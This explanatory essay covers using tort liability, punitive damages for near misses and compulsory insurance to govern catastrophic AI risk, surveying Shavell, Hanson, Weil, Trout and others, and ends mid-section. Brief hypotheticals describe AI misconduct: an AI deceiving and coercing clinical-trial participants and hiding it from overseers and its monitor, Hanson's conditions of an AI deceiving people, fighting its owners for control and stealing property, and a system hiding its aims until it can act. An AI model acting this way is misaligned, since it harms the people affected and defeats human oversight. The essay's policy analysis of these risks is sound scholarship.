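# Lawsuits as regulation for uncertain AI risks

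## Lawsuits as a form of regulation before AI

Regulation by lawsuit uses private claims for damages to control dangerous activities. A government that wants fewer accidents can write safety rules and send inspectors. It can also let injured people sue, and leave companies to decide how much safety is worth paying for. Since 2023 several American legal scholars, most prominently Gabriel Weil, have argued that much of the regulation of advanced AI should happen through lawsuits. Economists of law had already studied when society should control a risk through rules made in advance and when through the threat of lawsuits, but they had cars, factories and power plants in mind.

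Lawyers call the rules, licences and inspections that apply before any harm occurs *ex ante regulation*. They call a duty to pay that arises only after harm *ex post liability*. For example, a fire code may require a hotel to install sprinklers (regulation), and a guest may sue the hotel after a fire (liability). Most risky activities are subject to both.

### The basic terms

A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. For example, a cyclist can sue a driver who knocked her down. Most tort claims allege *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. The cyclist wins if the driver was reading a text message and usually loses if the driver was careful. Under *strict liability*, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The owner of a pet tiger that escapes and mauls a neighbour must pay however secure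 the cage was. American courts also apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, which are uncommon activities that remain risky even when done carefully. Blasting is the standard example. A demolition firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's foundations must pay for the damage even if its crew made no mistakes.

*Products liability*, the rules that make sellers pay for harm from defective products, combines strict liability with something close to negligence. A carmaker must pay for a crash caused by one badly assembled brake, no matter how well it ran the factory. But a claim that the whole brake design was unsafe often depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the carmaker was negligent.

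A plaintiff who wins receives *compensatory damages*, which cover losses such as the cyclist's hospital bill and missed wages. *Punitive damages* are an additional award meant to punish or deter. A jury might add them against a carmaker whose managers knew the brake was faulty and kept selling the car.

### Private attorneys general

Someone who sues over an injury also helps strangers, because the defendant and similar firms learn how much carelessness can cost them. American lawyers often call such a plaintiff a *private attorney general*, a private person whose lawsuit enforces the law on the public's behalf. Judge Jerome Frank, of the federal appeals court in New York, coined the phrase in *Associated Industries of New York State, Inc. v. Ickes* (1943).

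In the case, federal officials had raised the minimum price of soft coal by 20 cents a ton in a market area that included New York. An association of New York firms, many of them large coal buyers, asked the court to review the orders. The government answered that coal consumers could never bring such a challenge, because an official called the Bituminous Coal Consumers' Counsel represented them and that official had not gone to court. Frank disagreed. He reasoned that because Congress can authorise the Attorney General to sue an official who oversteps a statute, it can authorise anybody else to do so, "even if the sole purpose is to vindicate the public interest". He compared this to the *qui tam* action, in which a citizen sues someone who has defrauded the government and keeps part of the recovery (half, under the act he cited). The Supreme Court vacated the decision as moot that same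 year (Van Houweling, 2024), but lawyers kept using the phrase.

In the strict sense, a private attorney general is someone who sues under a statute that lets private people enforce the law in the public interest. Such statutes often make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees. In the loose sense, the term covers any injured plaintiff whose suit also deters harmful conduct, and the contingent-fee lawyers who bring such suits for a share of the award and earn nothing if they lose.

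An ordinary tort suit against an AI company counts as regulation only in the loose sense. No statute appoints the plaintiff to enforce the law on the public's behalf. The plaintiff wants compensation and the lawyer wants a fee, so deterrence is a by-product. People therefore sue only where they have already been injured, can trace the injury to a defendant and can expect an award large enough to cover the cost of proving it. This matters a good deal for rare and severe risks, because a dangerous practice that has not yet hurt anyone gives nobody a claim for damages.

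### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits and when to rely on rules. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984, uses four tests to compare them.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability has the advantage when a firm understands better than any public authority how likely its activity is to hurt people and what prevention would cost, because it gives the firm a reason to act on what it knows without first having to explain it to an official. A regulator with poorer information will write a rule that is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. But a public agency can sometimes know more than the firms do, because it can pool accident reports from a whole industry or pay for toxicology that no single firm would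 fund. Weil's case for AI liability relies heavily on this test, since he holds that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. But the test only compares firms with regulators, and the better informed of the two may still not know enough.

The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could cause more harm than it could ever compensate, or when it might escape being sued. Victims may each lose too little to bother suing, fall ill decades later, or be unable to show which of several factories made them ill. A firm that expects to pay for only some of the harm it does will take too little care. Courts can in principle make up for the missing lawsuits by awarding punitive damages in the cases that do reach them, but this does not work against a firm that has run out of money.

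The last test is what each system costs to run, and liability is usually cheaper. Inspectors must visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones, while courts applying the negligence rule examine a firm's conduct only after harm has occurred. In a stylised model, Shavell (2012) later showed that this makes the rule cheaper to enforce than regulation, and that courts should therefore tend to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. The saving is largest where accidents are rare.

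Shavell applied the four tests together and found the existing division between liability and regulation broadly sensible. He concluded that liability should mainly govern the activities that lead to typical torts, while activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly regulated in important respects.

His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that it is generally better to use liability and regulation together. Neither works properly alone, because regulators lack knowledge of the risk and firms know that they might not be sued or might be unable to pay. A minimum standard holds back firms that have little to fear from a lawsuit, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives firms with unusually dangerous operations a reason to do more than the minimum.

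The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue against always adding full tort liability to safety regulation. They consider activities whose benefits to society exceed what the innovating firm can earn from them, so that fear of litigation may discourage work that society would like to have. They argue that it can be worthwhile to gather some information about risk beforehand and set safety standards based on it. In their view, complying with those standards should sometimes rule out tort liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Their argument depends on the test of knowledge, because the government must be able to learn enough in advance to write decent standards.

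### When the injurer cannot pay

Shavell treated the test of ability to pay at greater length in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full the damages that a court would award. Take a firm with assets A whose activity will, with probability p, cause a harm H larger than A. Society's expected loss is pH. But a court can collect no more than A, so under strict liability the firm's expected payment is

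p × min(A, H) = pA, which is less than pH.

The victims bear the difference, p(H − A). Once the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets, H no longer affects the firm's expected loss, so a larger possible harm gives the firm no more reason to prevent it.

As a result, a judgment-proof firm takes too little care and may engage in activities it should avoid. Let x be the cost of care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The efficient level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the harm; at that point one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A solvent firm under strict liability bears both terms, so it chooses x*. A judgment-proof firm can lose only its assets, A, so it minimises x + p(x)A and spends too little on care. A risk-neutral firm should engage in the activity only if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)H, but if it is judgment-proof, it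 will do so whenever the benefit exceeds x + p(x)A. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because an accident could cost it at most its assets, which are worth far less than the harm to its neighbours.

Negligence rewards care more sharply than strict liability does, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. A firm whose assets fall somewhat short of H may therefore still find it cheapest to meet the negligence standard, though it will ignore the standard if its assets are low enough. But because a careful firm pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, even a rich firm may do too much of a dangerous activity. Strict liability can control the scale of the activity, but insolvency weakens incentives for care more under that rule.

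Shavell considered the available remedies and found all of them imperfect. Compulsory liability insurance makes a firm face the full expected cost of its activity through the premium. The firm also takes efficient care if insurers can observe and price its precautions, but in the model a fully insured firm takes no care if they cannot. Firms will often not buy cover voluntarily, since part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. In the model a risk-neutral firm with assets below H buys none. A minimum-asset requirement keeps out some firms that could have paid for the expected harm, though not for the worst case. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or to shareholders, which helps if those parties have money at stake and some control over what the firm does. Criminal penalties deter people who have no assets to lose, but they are costly to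 impose. Direct safety regulation does not depend on anyone's solvency, but it is limited by what the regulator knows, and a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the remaining harm. Shavell suspected that some combination would work best but did not try to say which.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits produce information as well as putting a price on harm. In the United States, a pretrial procedure called *discovery* lets each side demand the other's documents, question its employees under oath and have experts examine the product. A plaintiff's lawyer who could earn a large fee has a strong incentive to search thoroughly.

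The best-known evidence comes from cars. In *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, Reynolds (2017) studied lawsuits that preceded safety recalls in the United States, including those over General Motors ignition switches and Takata airbags. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns to protect access to the civil courts, summarizes the main results. In the cases examined, lawyers uncovered defects whose existence or extent manufacturers, regulators and the public had not known. Recalls that followed litigation were on average four times larger than other recalls, and the great majority involved more dangerous defects.

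I think a sceptic could fairly say that campaigners make too much of the fourfold difference. A dangerous defect in a popular car will produce more injuries, more lawsuits and a bigger recall, whether or not the lawsuits prompted the recall. The individual histories are better evidence, since they show lawyers finding things that the regulator had missed.

Regulators do not always see what lawyers find, however. Judges often issue protective orders that keep discovery documents confidential, and many settlements require silence. In January 2020 the Reuters article *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* described a few cases over several decades in which defective products killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people while protective orders hid information about the risk, sometimes for years. Victor Schwartz, a lawyer who has defended companies in civil suits, told reporters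 that this need not hinder the government, which can read about a case and subpoena the documents. David Friedman, a former official at the federal car safety agency, called that a catch-22 because officials cannot ask for documents that they do not know exist. According to Claims Journal, which carried the exchange, Friedman was at the agency during the 2014 recall over the General Motors switch, a defect ultimately linked to 124 deaths. His argument seems stronger than Schwartz's.

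### The case against regulation through litigation

Critics also object that regulation through lawsuits is less accountable to the public. In *Regulation through Litigation*, Viscusi (2002) examined the 1990s suits over cigarettes, guns and breast implants, and argued that litigation was becoming a way to put financial pressure on companies until they accepted negotiated regulatory policies. He argued that such policies involve less public input and less accountability than rules made by government. Some people outside industry had reservations too. At a Manhattan Institute panel with Viscusi, James Wootton of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recalled Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labour secretary, saying that the era of big government was over and the era of regulation through litigation had begun. Wootton said many people had taken Reich for an unqualified supporter of the change,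 but Reich had since indicated that he was not.

Critics also question whether courts are competent to regulate. A judge or jury has no staff of engineers and sees only one accident, through the evidence that two paid advocates choose to present. The court hears about the person a drug injured and little about the people it cured, yet its decision may set the rules for an industry. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* applies this objection to AI. It grants that case-by-case development of tort law would be hard to oppose if courts resolved disputes expertly and efficiently and litigants brought only meritorious suits, but argues that American courts do not work like that.

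One reply on accountability is that elected legislators play a larger policy role when Congress relies substantially on civil suits to enforce a statute. According to *Legislating for Litigation*, an article in the California Law Review, Congress writes such statutes in about twice as much detail and is much more likely to give an agency power to make rules as well. This is a good defense of private attorneys general in the strict sense. It is a much weaker defense of AI tort suits, because judges developed most of the governing law and Congress may have written none of it. Defenders of tort law have to rely instead on the power of legislatures to override judge-made rules whenever they choose.

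The complaint about courts' competence is stronger under negligence than under strict liability. To decide a negligence claim, a court must say what precautions a reasonable company would have taken, which is nearly the regulator's job. Under strict liability, it only has to decide whether the defendant's activity caused the harm and how large the loss was. Neither question is easy, but the court leaves the choice of precautions to the company.

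## Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses, 2023 to 2024

Compulsory insurance makes a judgment-proof firm careful only up to the largest sum that an insurer will cover. Some people think advanced AI could do far more harm than that, up to killing everyone. In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson suggested how liability might still deter such harm. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and destroys humanity, leaving nobody to sue. Because many specific things have to go wrong together for this to happen, Hanson expected many more cases in which only some of them did. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail. If owners had to pay heavily for such near misses, they would work to avoid them, which would also make the worst case less likely.

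Hanson proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and a formula for the damages owed:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and policymakers choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property, or its owners monitored it negligently. Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3. If an AI does $1 million of harm and four conditions contributed, its owner would owe $162 million. If all eight contributed, the owner would owe about $13 billion.

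The formula applies only when somebody has been injured, so it adds to an ordinary claim rather than creating a new one. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, one supporter guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst accidents. The supporter still preferred liability to a ban.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed legal proposal. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, cites Hanson's post but rejects the formula. In an April 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he called it fairly arbitrary, since many of the eight conditions are matters of degree and he saw no good reason to weight them equally. He would rather have juries estimate directly how much harm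 the developer risked.

### Why Weil prefers liability to taxes and rules

Weil starts from an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. AI companies and their customers enjoy most of the benefits of a powerful system, while strangers bear much of the risk. He asked AXRP's listeners to imagine a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company would take the bet, but the world should refuse it unless customers gain much more than they pay.

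The textbook answer to an externality is a tax, and Weil used to advocate one on carbon. But Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a tax suits carbon better than AI. Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, and every ton does about the same damage, but a flood victim cannot trace the flood to one car. With AI, it is hard to measure how much a particular training run or release adds to the risk, and a tax on the size of a system would charge careful and careless developers alike. However, victims can often trace their injuries to a specific system and the company behind it.

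Weil then applies Shavell's test of who knows more. Even the leading developers do not know how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and he expects regulators to know less. A regulator can require established precautions but would struggle to make a company look for new ones. Expecting to pay for harm gives a company a reason to look for them, or to wait six months for better tools.

Weil's last step is that a jury will know more than a regulator did, because by the time of the trial a particular system will have failed in a particular way. This step is weaker than it looks, partly because jurors who know that something went wrong may exaggerate how likely it was. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes research by Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi that found this hindsight bias makes juries poor at setting punitive damages. But even an unbiased jury could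 make only limited use of the failure, since Weil wants it to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of training or release. On his account, the failure can show the jury which dangers to examine but should not raise its estimate of how probable they were.

### Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Weil's proposal has three parts, which he was also due to present in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

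Weil wants strict liability because he thinks negligence law requires too little of developers. A plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows which precautions would have worked. Courts also keep the inquiry narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have released an AI system. He wants them to treat training and deploying systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that they could hold developers strictly liable without deciding that question.

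Strict liability does nothing about harms too large for anyone to pay for, which Weil calls uninsurable risks. To address them, he proposes awarding punitive damages in near-miss cases without the proof of malice or recklessness that American courts now require. He builds on work by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell on using punitive damages to make up for lawsuits that victims never bring. If only one victim in four sues, each one who does should recover four times the loss. Weil extends this to injuries that nobody could sue over. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although his paper sets the threshold for an uninsurable harm at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could prove it had more insurance.

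The remaining part of the proposal is compulsory liability insurance, with more cover required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would set the amount, and the developer could release the system only after finding an insurer, or investors willing to put up the money. The requirement is meant for companies whose leaders do not believe in the risk. The threat of a lawsuit will not worry them much, but they would still have to persuade an insurer who stands to lose money if they are wrong.

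### The clinical-trial example

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The system was *misaligned*, meaning that it did not pursue the goals its makers intended. The failure that revealed this was fairly small, but the company could not have been confident beforehand that it would be.

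Suppose that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the plaintiffs, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected a smaller ratio. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), a buyer who discovered that BMW had sold him a repainted car as new won $4,000 in compensation and, after the Alabama Supreme Court halved the jury's figure, $2 million in punitive damages. The justices found the punitive award grossly excessive. They held that defendants are entitled to fair notice of how severely a state may punish them, and that courts must consider how reprehensible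 the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation. It added that few awards above a single-digit ratio would survive, and that the limit may be lower still when compensation is substantial.

If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, the clinical-trial plaintiffs could collect $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the expected harm. A one-to-one limit would reduce that to $10 million, or 0.5%.

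Some precedent supports Weil's proposal. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in the BMW case that no buyer had faced any additional potential harm, which suggests that a near miss could justify a larger award. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and Weil would charge developers who had not. Under the State Farm decision, courts must also compare the award with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and may not punish a defendant for "other parties' hypothetical claims". Nearly all the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe would fall on other parties. Much of it would also fall outside any one state, and the BMW decision limits each state to protecting its own consumers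 and economy.

Weil suggests that a statute could address much of the concern about notice by warning developers in advance. That seems right, but a warning would not change the ratio.

Weil does not expect courts to make the change themselves. He told AXRP that courts did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, and that legislatures that reform tort law almost always limit liability. He hopes that if AI alarms politicians enough for them to consider a ban, making developers pay will look moderate. Legislators would also have to amend wrongful death law. In almost every state, wrongful death damages exclude the value of a life to the person who lost it, so on a literal reading, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero.

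### Allowing for near misses that never happen

Weil's example also has a gap in its arithmetic. A developer pays punitive damages only if the near miss happens and somebody wins a lawsuit over it. Let q be the probability of that, and let N be the expected harm from the catastrophe, $2 billion in the example. If the total award equals N, then a developer deciding whether to release the system expects to pay

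q × N, which is less than N.

If q is 10%, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To charge the full $2 billion, the court must divide it by q and award $20 billion. Each plaintiff would then receive $200 million, and the ratio would be 2,000 to 1.

Weil's general formula can make this correction, depending on how one reads it. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff's punitive damages as

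S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages. CT is the total compensable harm the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. If the clinical trial had a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, CT is $1 million. If the last fraction is set to one, each plaintiff receives $2 billion × $100,000 / $1 million, or $200 million, which is the correct figure. But later in the same post, Weil treats CT as the harm the system has actually done because, he argues, its owner will withdraw it after the first failure. CT is then $10 million, and the award falls back to $20 million.

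Whether the court divides by q also affects the developer's incentives. Suppose the developer trains the system not to lie to trial participants, which halves q but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. If the court divides by q, the award doubles and the developer's expected punitive damages stay at $2 billion. If it does not, the developer halves its expected punitive damages by removing a warning sign. Weil wants to avoid this second outcome. He says measures that reduce only the compensable harm should not lower expected punitive damages, unless they eliminate that harm altogether. His argument therefore works only if CT means expected harm.

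The last fraction, EP/EA, depends on how much the precautions that reduce the small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, so it is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. A participant whom the system deceived would probably receive more than one hurt by an ordinary software bug, because work to prevent deception is more likely to prevent a catastrophe as well. But because the formula divides by the average, these weights mostly affect how punitive damages are distributed among injuries and have little effect on the total.

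Dividing by q also means that defendants may again be unable to pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that the scheme depends on how often near misses occur. Punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. In the clinical-trial example, a $1 trillion catastrophe is 100 times the $10 billion that policies now cover at most, so near misses must be at least 100 times as likely as catastrophes. That requires a q of at least 20%, since at 10% the award would be $20 billion, which nobody could pay.

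The Supreme Court has shown little sympathy for this kind of multiplication. In the State Farm case, Utah's highest court had relied on testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, but the justices overturned the award.

### Tort law as centrepiece or gap-filler

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave lawsuits a smaller role than Weil did. They thought tort law could fill the gap until the government regulated frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and could support the regulation afterwards. They argued that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and that an industry will find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied with his essay on tort law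 as the centrepiece of AI governance.

One of their concerns was that judges may clarify the law too slowly to guide developers, because tort claims can take years or decades to reach judgment and most settle first. Weil agrees, and wants legislatures to announce the rules in advance. He argues that companies respond to the liability they expect, so the law can influence them before anyone has won a case. This is a good answer, but Weil's scheme would need new legislation, as regulation would, so it gives up one of the attractions of tort law, which is that it already exists.

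Van der Merwe and colleagues also doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, because of the judgment-proof problem and because judges sometimes limit enormous liabilities. They recommended safety requirements to make up for these limits. Weil's answer is the near-miss award. They also argued that the companies keenest to release a system may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers, and that the threat of damages will not restrain a company that does not expect to cause harm. For this second problem, Weil relies on compulsory insurance, which he admits is partly a form of ex ante regulation.

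They shared Schwartzstein and Shleifer's worry that liability may discourage socially valuable work, and thought strict liability was more likely to do so. Weil replies that the government should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than by letting companies impose risks on strangers for free. He adds that rules written by poorly informed regulators would inhibit innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk. His reply works in principle, but it depends on Congress being able to direct subsidies to the right research, which takes much of the knowledge that Weil doubts regulators have.

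They also disagreed about nuclear power, though less than Weil suggests. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear operators, requires them to insure up to the cap and leaves the public to bear most of the risk beyond it. Weil's critics had mentioned the Act only as an example of a legislature replacing judge-made liability rules, but he took them to be offering it as a model for AI. His objection to that model is still useful. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims and regulators already know how to make the plants safe. Nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

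The independent researcher Cristian Trout views the nuclear precedent more favourably in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout argues that clear liability and mandatory insurance can direct resources to risk modelling and safe design, and so make later regulation easier.

Ramakrishnan has since become more critical of lawsuits, and in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls tort liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse.

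### Trout's objections to near-miss damages

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that the near-miss award is an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil concedes most of this, and the Supreme Court's decisions support it.

Trout also thinks that small harms that reliably indicate a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find. He expects courts to estimate the connection ad hoc, with widely varying results and without using all the available information. Weil has suggested that specialists could test a system for each route to catastrophe, estimating the chance that it could take the route and the chance that it would if it could. They would then add up the expected harms to get a minimum for N. Weil also argues that every safety policy depends, at least implicitly, on some estimate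 of the risk.

That is true, but some policies need more precise risk estimates than others. A regulator can justify requiring a cheap safety test if the expected harm is well above the cost of the test. A jury has to choose a number, so if one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 2%, the clinical-trial award is either $2 billion or $20 billion, depending on which estimate the jury accepts.

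Trout's remaining objection is that such awards would send developers a noisy signal about what to fix, and that developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than good safety research. Weil told AXRP that it is acceptable for juries to be inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average. This argument fails when the largest awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose juries award $20 billion in one case out of ten and nothing in the others. The average award is $2 billion, but a company that can pay only $10 billion expects to lose $1 billion. Trout would prefer a compulsory government programme that charges developers a fee based on risk before any harm occurs.

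### The limits Weil concedes

Weil accepts that his scheme will not work for catastrophes that come without warning. If developers and insurers are confident that a system will not cause a smaller accident first, they have little reason to fear punitive damages. He told AXRP that the scheme can work without a near miss occurring, as long as companies think one is likely, and that even if a given system would give no warning, a very similar one might. He sees no strong reason to expect catastrophes without near misses, but he would consider requiring government approval before release if such a reason emerged. His concession about catastrophes without warning is the most damaging he makes, because a system capable enough to hide its aims until it can achieve them is both more dangerous and less likely to get its developer sued.

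Strict rules in one country may also drive developers to another. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that a foreign company would still be liable for injuring people in the United States, but that a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that one with China is feasible. Governments are even harder to deter, because the law often shields them from suits and officials care more about votes than damages. If a government took over its country's leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its deterrent effect.

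Lawsuits also cannot do much about races between developers. Weil imagines Meta publishing the workings of a model called Llama 4. Chinese companies learn from it and begin to catch up, so OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system too early, and the system hurts someone. Meta's decision helped cause the injury, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open models directly.

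Some harms give nobody a legal claim. If AI-generated propaganda swings an election, for example, no voter can sue for damages. Weil doubts that this risk is large, but agrees that other policies would have to deal with it.

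## Insurers and legal scholars test the proposal, 2025 to mid-2026

Weil relies on compulsory insurance to restrain developers who do not believe in the risk. This works only if insurers ask hard questions and charge reckless companies more. Some of the closest evidence on whether they do comes from cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data theft.

### The record of cyber insurance

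In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer. The insurers began with hardly any data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and kept them quiet. Early policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to report. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. After a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise, they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

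Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, such as how a company had configured its encryption, and they feared losing customers if they inspected more closely. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and companies that spent more on security often got no discount. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept such information out of the record to keep it from plaintiffs. Insurance limited customers' liability without making attacks much less likely.

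Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for many kinds of AI. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are public and may be frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models. But if a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Experts do not agree on which safeguards work best, and a fault in one popular model could injure thousands of policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments require companies to report risks and incidents, which would also give insurers information they could use.

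The comparison with cyber insurance fits the few companies that build the most capable AI systems less well than it fits businesses that use AI. An insurer cannot send engineers to every small firm that buys a policy, but it could afford to send them to half a dozen developers.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm in spite of it. Trout argues that customers must have been taking too little care before they were insured, perhaps because they could not pay for the worst accidents or were racing their competitors. The insurer must also be able to make them more careful, which depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market.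 Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less with defective products, which market forces already give companies some reason to make safer.

Trout thinks frontier AI has plenty of room for improvement but doubts that the market will supply it unaided. Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The mandate would rule out pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so can't discipline it.

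Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, responds to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout now works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining. Trout points out that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI is also easier to test than a nuclear reactor, because an insurer can pay people to attack a live system and see what fails. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would make rapid expansion more expensive.

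Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. The insurers' result is impressive, but it is a single case, and reactors, unlike AI systems, do not gain new abilities every few months. Trout also gives insurers some of the credit for the later fall in safety incidents at American plants. Government inspectors were working in the same plants, so it is hard to know how much credit the insurers deserve.

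### The exclusions of 2026

While scholars argued about what insurers might do for AI safety, many insurers were preparing to stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. One proposed exclusion, by W.R. Berkley, covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse a claim just because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

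CSIS also reproduces an October 2025 chart showing how eight kinds of corporate insurance policy treat 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded, nine had limited cover and 13 had cover available.

Most of the exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and they respond to losses such as bad advice, defamation and copyright claims. Insurers fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of these claims at once. They can worry about that without having any view on whether AI might kill a million people, so these figures are not a forecast of catastrophe. An approved exclusion also only gives an insurer an option, and AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its own. Bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which many catastrophes would cause, were among the few harms that standard policies still covered, so an insurer could owe money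 for an AI disaster that it had never priced.

Developers can buy little insurance cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, or 3% of the $10 billion that Weil took as the usual ceiling for insurance policies. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. A legislature that required developers to carry $10 billion of cover would have to help create an insurer willing to sell it, which is roughly what Trout recommends.

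### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

If insurance cannot ensure that developers are able to pay damages, it matters more which liability rule gives better incentives to a company with too few assets to pay a court judgment. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main rule and opposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI.

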